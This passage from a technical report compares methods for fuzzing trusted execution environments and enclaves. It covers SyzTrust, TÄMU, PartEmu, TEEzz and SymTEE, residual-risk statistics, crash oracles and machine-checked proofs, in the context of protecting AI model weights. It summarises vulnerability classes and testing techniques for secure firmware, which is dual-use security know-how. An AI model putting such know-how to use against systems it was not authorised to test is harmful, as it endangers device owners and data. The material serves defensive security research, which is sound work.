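| Coverage on one half, bugs on the other | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Bugs on one program, bugs on another | 0.07 | 0.18 |

On FuzzBench, coverage predicted which fuzzers would find the most bugs in other programs better than bug counts did. On Magma, the two predicted this about equally well. Bug rankings from one program were almost unrelated to those from another. This is a reason for caution about SyzTrust, because Wang and colleagues compared the four fuzzers only on mTower. Ten runs reduce the influence of chance on that system, but the fuzzers might well rank differently on another.

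Ranking fuzzers over many programs is also a different task from judging how thoroughly somebody has tested one program. *Is Stateful Fuzzing Really Challenging?* (2024) notes that high code coverage does not imply high coverage of a program's internal states. It adds that ProFuzzBench, the only benchmark it identifies for fuzzers of stateful protocols, compares them by code coverage alone.

Other tests show branch coverage and state coverage diverging. *AFL-ICP* (2026) compares fuzzers on software for industrial control systems. On one program, a fuzzer called ChatAFL covered slightly more branches than AFLNet but far fewer states. *State-Aware Fuzzing of JavaScript Engines with LLM-Guided Instrumentation* (2026) examines 35 cases in the software that runs scripts in web browsers. In 12 of them, part of the engine's internal state changed while other code still relied on it. Two runs can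 take the same branches but differ in such a state.

Coverage is still useful, since a fuzzer can't find a flaw in code it never runs. But suppose a data centre tells the owner of some model weights that a fuzzer has run 90% of the code in its enclave. If the enclave keeps sessions, keys or permissions between requests, the owner would also need to know which combinations of these the fuzzer tried. Even SyzTrust gives only part of that information for a trusted operating system, because it tracks the state of cryptographic operations but not, for example, the state of connected peripherals.

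### Seventy flaws in three systems

Wang and colleagues then ran SyzTrust for 90 hours on each of three commercial systems: Samsung's mTower, Tsinglink Cloud's TinyTEE and Ali Cloud's Link TEE Air.

| System | States reached | Branches reached | Distinct flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link TEE Air | 182,324 | 10,710 | 19 |
| mTower | 3,994 | 2,105 | 38 |
| TinyTEE | 2,908 | 1,072 | 13 |

When the paper came out, the vendors had confirmed 28 of the 70 flaws and were still investigating the others. Ten flaws, all in mTower, had entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. By the 2024 talk, Wang and colleagues counted 19 CVE entries and patches for 34 of the 70 flaws.

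In 52 of the 70 entries in the paper's list, the system used an empty or invalid pointer (a memory address). Ten were buffer overflows, in which a program reads or writes past the end of a block of memory. Six were missing limits on how much memory a TA could request. These bugs can cause crashes, leak information or, in the worst cases, let an attacker run their own code.

Many of the pointer flaws are the same missing check in different functions. Wang and colleagues count each function separately, which is reasonable for a vendor who has to repair them all, but one design mistake can then add a dozen or more to the total. The totals are therefore a poor guide to which of the three systems is safest. Wang and colleagues suggest fixing these flaws by having the system check each pointer against a list of valid records.

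Some of the flaws seem to come from software designed for larger machines. mTower and TinyTEE resemble OP-TEE, and all three have similar weaknesses in how they allocate memory. On a microcontroller, which has very little memory, one excessive request can crash the system. Samsung and Tsinglink Cloud accepted the researchers' suggestion to add checks.

The two systems also load the trusted operating system and its TAs at fixed addresses, without the randomisation that makes such flaws harder to exploit on phones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that protections like this may need more resources than a small device has.

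SyzTrust detects flaws through the processor's fault registers, which record serious errors such as an access to an invalid address. It groups crashes by the last three functions in the chain of calls, and the researchers look for the cause by hand. The totals would not include a flaw that returns the wrong data or damages memory without causing a fault.

### What the tester needs

SyzTrust works only if the tester can install a TA and the board has tracing enabled. The paper's reviewers listed both as concerns. Wang and colleagues reply that these requirements are normal for microcontrollers, where one company supplies the trusted operating system and others build products with it. Those manufacturers need to add their own TAs, and all six major systems the researchers surveyed allow it. The five development boards they surveyed all have secure-world tracing enabled by default.

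Anyone can buy a microcontroller board, and the vendor supplies the trusted operating system as a binary that runs on it, whereas CROWBAR mostly depends on phone prototypes that are not available to everyone. But a test on such a board covers only that binary, not the TAs that a lock manufacturer adds, and it does not show whether the manufacturer turned off debugging before selling the lock.

State feedback needs more access than tracing, because the probe has to read secure memory directly. The same access could expose the keys the TEE is supposed to protect, so a finished product has to block it. All five boards can do this.

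Wang and colleagues expect to need the vendor's help to test trusted operating systems with a more closed supply chain, such as Qualcomm's. A vendor could provide a unit with debugging enabled and let the tester install a TA, but it would then also decide who can run the test.

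## TÄMU and other tests that work without on-device trace

A tester who cannot get a traceable device can copy the TA off the phone and run it elsewhere. Researchers call this rehosting when the TA runs in an emulator, a program that imitates one kind of processor on another. An emulator carries out every instruction itself, so it can report coverage without a trace unit, a prototype or a vendor's permission. But it lacks the rest of the phone, above all the trusted operating system that the TA relies on for memory, encryption and stored keys. The value of on-device trace therefore depends largely on how well an emulator can run TAs without that system.

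### Intercepting the calls

TÄMU, the emulator built by Mao and colleagues, leaves out the trusted operating system. It relies on the GlobalPlatform standard, which specifies the functions a TA may call and what each one must do. Phones implement these functions very differently, but the TA only makes the calls and uses the results.

The message-encrypting TA from the first section uses GlobalPlatform functions to allocate memory and encrypt, a standard C library function to copy the message, and a vendor-specific function to fetch the key. TÄMU runs the TA's own instructions in an emulator. When execution reaches the address of one of these functions, the emulator pauses the TA and runs TÄMU's replacement, a short piece of Python. The replacement reads the arguments, carries out the function's task and puts the result where the TA will read it. The TA then continues. Mao and colleagues had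 to write only one replacement for each standard function, because the function behaves the same on every phone that follows the standard.

Some replacements have to keep track of earlier calls. The one that allocates memory records which blocks the TA holds and puts a forbidden zone around each. TÄMU reports an error as soon as the TA reads or writes in a forbidden zone or frees the same block twice. On a phone, a TA that reads a few bytes past the end of its buffer may keep running, so the tester misses the error.

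To see how many TAs this approach could cover, Mao and colleagues extracted 337 TAs for seven TEEs from phone firmware of 2015, 2020 and 2025. The share written to the GlobalPlatform standard rose from 19% in 2015 to 40% in 2020 and more than 55% (82 TAs) in 2025. According to the paper's table, 78 of those 82 TAs (95%) also call vendor-specific functions, although the paper gives the proportion as 94%.

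TÄMU supports the four TEEs that follow the standard most fully: Samsung's TEEGRIS, Xiaomi's MiTEE, Beanpod, and T6. Their 67 TAs call 389 vendor-specific functions. None of these functions has a public specification, so an analyst might have to work out what each one does from the binary.

### Ten functions out of 389

Mao and colleagues decided which of these functions to write first with a method they call greedy high-level emulation. It starts from a map of which code blocks can lead to which others. It deletes every block that calls a missing function, because the emulator would have to stop there, and counts the blocks still reachable from the TA's entry points. It then tries each missing function in turn, picks the one that would make the most new blocks reachable, and repeats the process with that function in place.

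Suppose a TA has 100 blocks and calls three missing functions. Ten blocks can be reached without those functions. Another 30 require a logging function, and the remaining 60 require a permission check. Of those 60, 45 also require a function that reads the phone's serial number.

| Round | Gain from logging | Gain from permission check | Gain from serial number | Choice | Blocks now reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
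| 1 | 30 | 15 | 0 | Logging | 40 |
| 2 | – | 15 | 0 | Permission check | 55 |
| 3 | – | – | 45 | Serial number | 100 |

The greedy rule can choose poorly because it looks only one function ahead. In the example, an analyst with time for only two functions should write the permission check and the serial number, which together would make 70 blocks reachable instead of 55. But the rule assigns no value to the serial number until the permission check is written.

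This can have made little difference on the real TAs, because the first ten functions on the list made 90% of the blocks reachable. The standard functions alone made 39% reachable. That figure is low because Samsung's TAs contain 62% of all the blocks, and only 9% of those are reachable without one Samsung function, which checks whether a piece of memory is shared with the normal world. Adding that function raises the overall figure to 82%. For the other three TEEs together, the standard functions alone make about 88% of the blocks reachable.

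Many of the vendor functions also duplicate standard ones. Mao and colleagues examined the ten most useful for each TEE, 40 in all, and found a GlobalPlatform equivalent for 24, including Samsung's memory check, and a C library equivalent for five. Where a TA only checks whether a call succeeded, a replacement that returns "success" is enough.

These percentages describe the code that a run could reach in principle. Fuzzing reached much less of it.

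### Seventeen flaws, twelve of them from fuzzing

According to the paper, Mao and colleagues fuzzed 30 of the 67 TAs that TÄMU can run, each five times for 24 hours. (They say in a blog post that they fuzzed all 67.) They chose TAs that take their input in a single buffer, so that one simple wrapper program would work for all of them. The others expect several buffers or values in a particular arrangement, and would have rejected almost every mutated input immediately.

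TÄMU executed about 100 runs a second, or roughly 1.3 billion over the whole campaign. The fuzzer, AFL++, executed 22% of the reachable blocks. The share ranged from 30% for Xiaomi's TEE to 8% for T6.

| TEE | TAs fuzzed | Distinct crashes | Crashes from real bugs | Crashes from missing functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEEGRIS | 16 | 23 | 0 | 23 |
| MiTEE | 10 | 98 | 84 | 14 |
| Beanpod | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
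| T6 | 2 | 31 | 28 | 3 |
| All | 30 | 154 | 112 | 42 |

More than a quarter of the crashes were false alarms that occurred when a TA called a vendor function TÄMU did not have. They are easy to recognise because Mao and colleagues deliberately made every call to a missing function crash. Returning a wrong value instead would be worse, because the TA might then take a path it could never take on a phone.

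The paper reports 17 previously unknown flaws in 11 TAs. It attributes 12 of them, in nine TAs, to the fuzzing campaign and the other five to TÄMU's development. Three of those five are type confusions, in which a TA treats a number from the normal world as a memory address because it never checked the parameter's type. The fuzzing campaign could not have found a type confusion, because the wrapper always supplied parameters of the right type. The campaign also sent each TA one request at a time, so it would have missed any flaw that appears only after a particular sequence of requests.

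The campaign also found no flaws in Samsung's TAs. This may be partly because Samsung's own researchers had published a study of TA fuzzing in 2020, but AFL++ also covered only 19% of the reachable blocks in those TAs.

Mao and colleagues then tried to trigger the 17 flaws on ordinary phones. They could not test five, which were in TAs that their phones did not have, because a phone will not load a TA signed for a different model. They triggered 11 of the other 12. The remaining flaw was a write four bytes past the end of a buffer, which TÄMU reported but which did not crash the phone, where the trusted operating system arranges memory differently. TÄMU also detected all six of the already published flaws they tried on it.

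TÄMU does not run the vendor's library code, so it would miss a flaw there. It also does not yet support Kinibi or Qualcomm's QSEE, the two major systems that follow the standard least. QSEE ran on more than 60% of Android phones in 2019, and it also ran on the Pixels that CROWBAR tested.

Fan, Chang and Shie (2025), in *Qualcomm Trusted Application Emulation for Fuzzing Testing*, partly fill that gap. They took the Widevine TA, which protects films, from a Pixel 4 and ran it in an emulator with Qualcomm's shared library. Their fuzzing found a flaw that was already public, and they report no new ones. They aimed the fuzzer directly at the function known to contain the flaw and filled in its other parameters by hand. The result shows that the emulator works, but it is little evidence of how well it would search a TA when nobody knows where to look. Fuzzing an inner function directly can also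 produce false alarms, because the inputs skip the checks that a real request would have to pass. Fan and colleagues traced the function's callers to establish which parameters an outsider controls.

### Emulating more of the phone

*PARTEMU*, the 2020 Samsung study by Harrison, Vijayakumar and colleagues, took the opposite approach to TÄMU. It booted the vendor's own trusted operating system in an emulator and ran the TAs on top of it. The operating system needs a bootloader, a secure monitor and hardware. The researchers replaced these with simple stand-ins where they could, and reused the original software where the connections were too complex. To start four trusted operating systems, including QSEE and Kinibi, they had to supply 52 data values, 17 secure monitor calls and the behaviour of 235 hardware registers.

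PartEmu reports fuzzing 194 TAs from 12 phone vendors and one maker of connected devices, stopping at the first crash or after 5 million runs. Forty-eight of the TAs crashed. Eight of those needed only one byte of input to crash, so any fuzzer would have found them. Another crashed only on a specific 40-byte input, which a fuzzer without coverage feedback would have had almost no chance of producing.

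Harrison and colleagues owned devices for 24 of the 48 crashes and reproduced all 24. Only three of the other 24 involved TAs that use special hardware, so even if those three were false alarms, 45 of the 48 would be real. This is a better record than TÄMU's, as one would expect when the original operating system handles the calls. However, the emulator takes effort and inside knowledge to build, and Samsung never released it.

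Running the whole system also let Harrison and colleagues fuzz QSEE itself, where they found crashes in 3 of 124 calls. One crash occurred when the normal world asked QSEE to load a TA that it had already loaded. On a phone, Android's driver checks for this and never sends the request, so an ordinary test through the driver would have missed the flaw. An attacker who controls the kernel can skip the check.

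The secure monitor runs below the trusted operating system, and CROWBAR and SyzTrust did not test it. *EL3XIR* (Lindenmeier, Payer and Busch, 2024) emulated seven monitors from six vendors. A monitor spends much of its time reading hardware registers, and it gets stuck if they don't return the right values. EL3XIR has the fuzzer generate these values, so part of each input is the request to the monitor and the rest supplies what the registers return. Coverage guidance then keeps the values that let the monitor reach new code.

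This and the information about request formats that Lindenmeier and colleagues extracted from Linux source code together increased coverage by between 14% and 51% over a fuzzer modelled on Samsung's. They also raised the number of bugs found from 19 to 34, of which 17 were relevant to security. Vendors had confirmed 14 of the bugs by the time of publication. Because the answers are invented, a crash may depend on a value that the real hardware never returns, and Lindenmeier and colleagues could repeat only some of the crashes on devices.

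### Staying on the phone without coverage

The simplest way to avoid emulation errors is to test on an ordinary phone and accept that coverage can't be measured. In *TEEzz* (2023), Busch, Machiry and colleagues tried to compensate by learning how requests are structured. They recorded exchanges between Android and the TAs, then worked out each field's type and which values from one reply reappear in a later request. If one request creates a key and the next uses it, TEEzz sends the new key's identifier in the second request instead of a random number.

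TEEzz found 40 distinct bugs in 18 TAs on four Google and Huawei phones. Some crashes left a phone unusable until a factory reset.

Busch and colleagues also compared TEEzz with coverage-guided fuzzers. They instrumented the TAs of the open-source OP-TEE so that versions of AFL++ could use coverage. TEEzz used no coverage, but it did better than the coverage-guided fuzzers on TAs that keep state between requests. It was also the only fuzzer to find three of the 13 new bugs in these TAs. At least for TAs that keep state, knowing how requests fit together may help a tester more than the branch coverage that trace provides. Testers can also combine the two, since the format information that TEEzz uses improved the results of coverage-guided fuzzing.

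LightEMU, by Shan and colleagues, runs a TA as an ordinary program in the normal world of an Arm development board and substitutes its own code for the calls to the trusted operating system. The TA runs directly on an Arm processor rather than in an emulator, and the board's trace unit can record it because it is no longer in the secure world. Shan and colleagues justify leaving out the trusted operating system with a survey of 180 published TrustZone vulnerabilities, 146 of which were in TAs.

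They tested eight TAs at about 100 runs a second and found three crashes. They then repeated the fuzzing in an emulator, which collected coverage in software and ran at about 8 runs a second. After 24 hours it had found the same crashes. Three crashes are weak evidence, but this is the closest this literature comes to a direct comparison of hardware trace and emulation on the same TAs, and the only advantage of trace was speed. TÄMU has since also reached about 100 runs a second without trace, though on different TAs and a different computer.

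Shan and colleagues also checked whether a TA behaves the same outside its TEE. They recorded 10,000 fuzzing inputs to a sample TA in the secure world, replayed them in the normal world, and compared the two traces. The coverage looked similar in a pair of heat maps, but they didn't quantify the agreement.

### Solving for the input

All these methods search by trial and error, whereas symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, follows the program along each possible path, and collects the conditions the input must meet to take that path. For the three-letter toy program, a solver can work out the crashing input from the three checks without guessing. But the number of paths can double with each independent check, so large programs soon become unmanageable.

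In *Finding 1-Day Vulnerabilities in Trusted Applications*, Busch and Dirsch (2020) used the differences between an old version of a TA and a patched one to choose which parts to explore. This let them reproduce a critical flaw that the vendor had already fixed.

*Finding Missing Input Validation in TEEs via LLM-Assisted Symbolic Execution* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents SymTEE, which uses a language model to do the work that takes up most of an analyst's time. SymTEE first scans a TA's source code for places where it copies memory without an apparent check on the length. It then gives the surrounding function to OpenAI's GPT-5, which writes stand-ins for the TEE's functions, a small program that marks the attacker's inputs as unknowns, and the condition that counts as a failure. A standard symbolic execution tool then looks for an input that meets that condition.

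SymTEE found 24 of 26 known flaws, at an average cost of about 5 cents each. It missed the other two because its initial scan failed to pick out the relevant code. Ma and colleagues also report no false alarms, but this means little because all 26 test cases contained a flaw. A fair test would include functions that check their inputs correctly. Eleven of the cases came from two open-source projects, and the other 15 were artificial. The method needs source code, which limits it mostly to vendors and open-source projects. Still, the results suggest that writing stand-ins, the most laborious part of rehosting, may soon require much less human work.

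### When trace still matters

The table sets these methods beside the two that rely on trace from the secure world.

| Method | Real hardware | Coverage visible | Access needed | Runs per second | Sources of false results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWBAR | Yes | Yes, by trace | Prototype with secure-world trace | About 14 | Errors that cause no crash; gaps in the trace |
| SyzTrust | Yes | Yes, by trace | Development board; permission to install a TA | About 0.16 (sequences of calls) | Errors that cause no fault |
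| TEEzz | Yes | No | Ordinary phone under full administrative control | About 10 | Errors that cause no crash; crashes that are hard to repeat |
| LightEMU | Yes, but outside the TEE | Yes, by trace | Readable TA; Arm board with trace | About 100 | Stand-ins for the operating system |
| PartEmu | No | Yes | Readable firmware; detailed knowledge of the system | About 10 to 20, going by Mao and colleagues' comparison | Hardware missing from the emulator |
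| TÄMU | No | Yes | Readable TA that follows the standard | About 100 | Missing functions; different memory layout; libraries left out |
| EL3XIR | No | Yes | Readable secure monitor | No comparable figure | Invented hardware responses |
| Fan and colleagues | No | Yes | Readable Qualcomm TA | No comparable figure | Skipped checks |
| SymTEE | No | Not needed | Source code | No comparable figure | Errors in the model's stand-ins or failure condition |

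Emulation makes on-device trace unnecessary when the tester can read the TA's binary and the TA interacts with the phone mostly through documented functions. It is faster than CROWBAR, catches errors that would go unnoticed on a phone, and returns to a clean state without a reboot. A tester can also run as many emulated copies as there are processors available, while each extra copy of CROWBAR needs another prototype.

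Encrypting the firmware removes that option. Huawei encrypts its TEE firmware, and Busch and colleagues note that an encrypted TA can run only on the device. Lindenmeier and colleagues found that recent updates for the newest Samsung and Huawei phones encrypt the secure monitor too. Unless the vendor cooperates, the tester can then only send black-box requests or, on the rare device that permits it, use trace. If vendors keep encrypting more of their firmware, on-device methods will become more important again.

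Testing the hardware itself also requires a real chip. Harrison and colleagues' emulator has no fingerprint sensor and no model of the custom unit that Qualcomm's chips use to protect memory shared between the normal and secure worlds. An emulator contains only the protection its developers wrote, so a test in it cannot show whether the chip's own protection works.

The same division applies to remote attestation. An emulator can run the exact software whose hash appears in a launch measurement. If a tester finds a flaw this way and confirms it on one device, that is a reason to distrust every machine that reports the same hash. The hash does not cover the circuits that keep the operator out of the enclave's memory, and the tester needs the chip to test those.

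## What a fuzzing result does and does not show

A repeatable crash on a real device proves that an enclave's software has a flaw. More often, though, a vendor will have fixed the known crashes and will tell the owner of the model weights that the latest version went through a long fuzzing campaign without any. That is much weaker evidence. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) explains the difference in terms of logic. Testing can show that something exists, such as an input that causes a failure, because one example is enough. But the claim that software is safe covers all inputs, and a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them.

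### The chance that the next input shows something new

Some researchers have argued that a clean campaign, however long, gives no degree of confidence that the program is free of flaws. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, disagrees, using statistics from ecology. An ecologist who samples insects in a rain forest never catches every species, but the sample gives some idea of how many are missing. If many species turned up only once, the ecologist has probably missed many others. If every species turned up dozens of times, the list is probably close to complete. Böhme treats each input as an insect and the path it takes through the program as its species. The Good-Turing estimate is then:

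chance that the next input takes a new path ≈ paths seen exactly once / number of inputs

To see why this works, imagine shuffling the inputs into a random order. The last one takes a new path only if no other input took the same path. The chance of that is the number of paths seen exactly once divided by the number of inputs. The next input has nearly the same chance of taking a new path.

Böhme ran AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had seen 447 paths exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would reach a new path was 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, it had seen 95 paths exactly once, which lowered the estimate to 0.8 in a million, and it had found no crashes. A crash would count as a new path, so the estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash. At 24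 hours, a tester could expect to wait about 15 minutes for each new path and might reasonably stop.

A related formula estimates how many paths the fuzzer could find if it ran forever. At 24 hours, the estimate was that AFL had found about 98% of the total, with roughly 110 paths left. AFL then found about 300 more over the next six days. The error is small for a program with more than 5,000 known paths, but it made the search look more complete than it was.

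These figures cover only the inputs a particular fuzzer can generate. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reachable Coverage* that a fuzzer cannot find bugs in code it cannot reach, and that identifying exactly which code is reachable would amount to solving software verification. The TÄMU campaign, for example, could have run for a year without revealing anything about type confusions.

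### When the fuzzer learns

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that all inputs come from the same distribution. A coverage-guided fuzzer breaks this assumption whenever it adds a seed, because it then starts searching somewhere new.

With the toy program that crashes on "bad", a fuzzer that always mutates its most advanced seed finds "baz" after 1,536 inputs on average. Its path is then the only one seen exactly once, so the estimate is 1 in 1,536. Within a few more attempts, another input will probably fail at the third check too. No path has then been seen exactly once, so the estimate drops to zero. But the next input now has a 1 in 768 chance of causing the crash, up from zero when the fuzzer was mutating "xyz".

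Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (ESEC/FSE 2021) proposed corrections for this. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) summarises their result as showing that existing approaches significantly underestimate the risk. Lee and Böhme describe two of the corrections in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2025). The first counts only what the fuzzer has seen since it last added a seed, but its estimates are still sometimes too low. The second, which worked better, makes a separate estimate for each seed and weights it by how often the fuzzer picks that seed. If a seed has produced nothing that appeared exactly once, its estimate is 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of attempts. After 100 unsuccessful attempts on "baz", that gives 1 in 102. The true figure is 1 in 768, so the estimate is too high, which is safer than too low.

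When the fuzzer does not adapt, the usual error is instead an overestimate. Testers often count blocks of code rather than whole paths, and a single input can reach many new blocks. In an example from Lee and Böhme, the hundredth input enters a rarely used part of a program and raises the number of blocks seen only once from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 inputs gives 10.2, which cannot be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one block seen only once. There are three, so the estimate is 3%.

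On eight real programs, the new estimate's median error was a fifth of the older one's. A tester who used the older estimate to decide when to stop would have wasted about seven times as much time as one who used the new estimate. The new estimate is still an upper limit on the chance of finding a bug, since most newly reached code contains none. Nobody can calculate the exact chance without knowing which inputs trigger the undiscovered bugs.

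### Fifty thousand tests without a failure

On a phone with trace switched off, a tester can count the tests run but not the blocks or paths they reached. If each test has the same independent chance *p* of failing, the chance that *n* tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so after *n* tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*.

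SyzTrust takes 6.29 seconds per test, so it can run about 51,500 tests in 90 hours. If it had found no flaws in one of the three systems it tested for that long, the upper bound on that system's failure rate would have been 3/51,500, or about 0.006%. The table gives the same calculation for two faster systems, also assuming no failed tests.

| Campaign | Tests | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
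| SyzTrust, 90 hours | 51,500 | 1 in 17,000 |
| CROWBAR, one day at 14 runs a second | 1.2 million | 1 in 400,000 |
| TÄMU, five days on one TA at 100 runs a second | 43 million | 1 in 14 million |

The bounds apply only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, and they are approximate for these fuzzers because their inputs are not independent. They could still help somebody worried about accidents. If a system's everyday requests resembled the test inputs, its operator could expect at most about one failure in 17,000 requests after a SyzTrust campaign that found no failures.

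An attacker, however, chooses the input. One in 16.8 million random three-character inputs crashes the toy program. An unguided fuzzer running for a day at 14 runs a second would have a 93% chance of missing the crash, and the tester would correctly report a failure rate below 1 in 400,000. An attacker who had read the program would send "bad" and crash it on the first attempt. The same input would work on every other machine running that program.

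If a fuzzing campaign finds nothing, an attacker who uses the same fuzzer and seeds on a similar budget would probably find nothing either. But attackers can also read the code, which AI models have made much easier, and the failure rate on randomly mutated inputs puts no limit on what they can find that way. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to examine 281 open-source projects. This produced 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. Outside security firms checked 1,900 and confirmed 1,726.

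### Failures that do not crash

A fuzzer also needs a rule, called an oracle, for deciding that something has gone wrong. In most of the tests on phones and microcontrollers, the oracle was a crash or a processor fault. But someone attacking a TEE may have other goals, and Wang and colleagues include extracting confidential information among them. An enclave could send out the key to the weights, sign a report about software that is not running, or accept an old version with known flaws. In each case, the program could finish normally and return "success".

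Suppose an enclave has to refuse any software older than version 10, but the programmer has compared the version numbers as text. The enclave then accepts version 9 as newer than version 10, because the character "9" comes after "1". A fuzzer might run this code within minutes and record it as covered without reporting an error. Fuzzing for longer would not reveal the flaw. The residual-risk estimate could approach zero with the flaw still in place, because Böhme's guarantee applies only to vulnerabilities that the test can detect.

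Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* reports a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in connected devices and industrial systems. The flaw allowed certificate forgery and scored 9.1 out of 10 for severity. A similar flaw in an attestation verifier could cause it to accept a report that did not come from a genuine chip.

*Mutation Analysis* (2022) calls crash oracles "sound but not complete", meaning that a crash indicates a real fault, but many faults cause no crash. It proposes measuring what a test misses by planting small faults in the program and counting how many the test fails to detect. If a planted fault removed the version check, for example, a fuzzer that detects only crashes would probably miss it, even with full coverage of the remaining code.

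Mutation analysis, which plants small faults in a program and counts how many the tests miss, tests the oracle as well as the inputs. If one campaign misses more planted faults than another, it probably leaves more real defects, but the count doesn't measure how many remain. The method assumes that tests able to catch small faults will usually catch larger ones. The tester also has to alter the program many times, which is impossible with a signed TA on a retail phone but could be done in an emulator.

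Several published oracles detect more than crashes. AddressSanitizer, which Böhme used on libjpeg-turbo, adds checks to a program at compile time so that it stops on memory errors, including ones that would otherwise go unnoticed. TÄMU's forbidden zones do a similar job without the source code. Both detect only memory errors, so they would miss the faulty version check.

Differential testing can look for a leak by comparing two runs. For example, the tester could send the same request to an encryption TA under two different keys and compare the response times. If the times consistently differ, they reveal something about the key, even though both replies are correct. The tester must be able to change the key, which may be impossible on a finished device. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) also notes that the method gives no guarantee about the worst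 case. After a campaign finds a small difference, another input might still produce a much larger one. The paper applies extreme value theory to this problem, the branch of statistics used to estimate the risk of rare events such as floods.

Property-based testing checks a program against rules that its results should always obey. For the version check, the rule could be that the enclave never accepts a version below the minimum. Tests with randomly chosen pairs of version numbers would soon find a violation. But somebody has to think of the rule, and the documentation needed for that may not be public if the TA is a vendor's.

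Anthropic had an AI agent work out rules from each function's documentation and existing tests, then try to break them. The researchers ran it on more than 100 popular Python packages. One bug it found was in a function in the numerical library NumPy, which returned wrong results without crashing. The agent's proposed fix was wrong, and the researchers had to trace the cause themselves. This does not invalidate the finding, because anyone can run the failing example.

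A language model can also look for violations of rules that nobody has written down. For example, it can flag an enclave that accepts old software, even if nobody has specified that it shouldn't. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of doing this and finds that the simplest methods work best. The model's reports still need checking. In the review of the 281 projects, about one in eleven of the checked reports was wrong, and nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119. A lack of reports also doesn't guarantee that there are no bugs.

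### What a machine-checked proof adds

Formal verification derives a conclusion about every possible run of a program from what each instruction can do, without running the program. A proof that the toy program never crashes would have to show that no input satisfies all three checks. An attempt at this proof would fail because "bad" satisfies them, and the failure would point to the bug.

Until recently, such proofs took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests because they were all in OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service. Anthropic turned the expected outcomes of these tests into statements for Claude to prove.

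According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points and took a few weeks to produce. Each proof shows that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could not test them all.

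OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof, far too many for people to read. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) explains that they don't need to, because a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid step. An AI model can therefore write the proof even if it often makes mistakes, and people can concentrate on whether it proves the statement they wanted.

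Even a very large fuzzing effort can miss many bugs. When Böhme wrote in 2018, OSS-Fuzz was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 projects, an average of somewhat under 200 billion per project. At that rate, a day without failures would put the upper bound on a project's failure rate at roughly 1 in 60 billion inputs. Yet OpenNET reports that Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads structured text files.

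Most of these proofs cover every input, but because their statements came from fuzz tests, a failure still means only a crash, a memory error or a failed check. A program that accepted version 9 in place of version 10 could pass. Proofs can show more if somebody supplies a fuller specification. OpenNET describes another proof from the same project, which shows that the Linux kernel's implementation of a compression format follows the published standard. An enclave's specification would have to state when the enclave may release a key and what it may sign.

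A proof is also only as reliable as its model of the machine. Anthropic's proofs concern programs that run a single thread on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified Linux. Keles points out that people have to trust the models of the processor and Linux, as well as the proof checker, and that a mistake in any of them could invalidate the result. He recommends saying that somebody has verified particular properties of a program, rather than that the program is "formally verified".

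Proofs about a compiled program require less trust than proofs about its source code, because nobody has to trust the compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the instruction set of most server processors. Proofs about machine code also suit remote attestation, because a verifier could keep a list of hashes of the programs that have been proven.

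A formally verified system can still have bugs in the parts its proof does not cover. *STADS* mentions a theft of 31 million dollars on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum in 2017. Researchers had formally verified that the protocol was cryptographically sound, but the thief exploited a flaw in its implementation. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a formally verified compression program written in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs about them. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that runs alongside every Lean program, which the proof did not cover. Fuzzing can find such errors because it runs the whole program, including the parts that a proof assumes are correct.

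For an enclave, one of those assumptions would be that the chip executes instructions correctly and that nobody outside can read or change its memory. A data centre operator has physical access to the machine and may be able to violate that assumption without sending the software any malformed requests.

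## Intel and AMD server enclaves: software tests and physical attacks

Unlike a phone's TEE, a server enclave has to withstand attacks by the company that runs the machine. That company decides what memory and devices the enclave gets, and it can open the case. The enclaves Intel and AMD offer for this situation protect either part of a single program or an entire virtual machine.

### A process or a whole virtual machine

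Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect an enclave, which is part of a running program. An ordinary program, the host application, loads the enclave into its own address space. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and lets the host application enter the enclave only at certain addresses. The enclave can read the host application's memory, but the host application can't read the enclave's. Like a TA on a phone, an SGX enclave is usually a small program that answers requests from software it doesn't trust.

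Intel's newer Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a customer's whole virtual machine, including its operating system and applications. The protected machine is called a confidential virtual machine (CVM). According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, software called the TDX module runs in a special processor mode and manages the boundary between the hypervisor and the CVM, while the hardware encrypts the CVM's memory.

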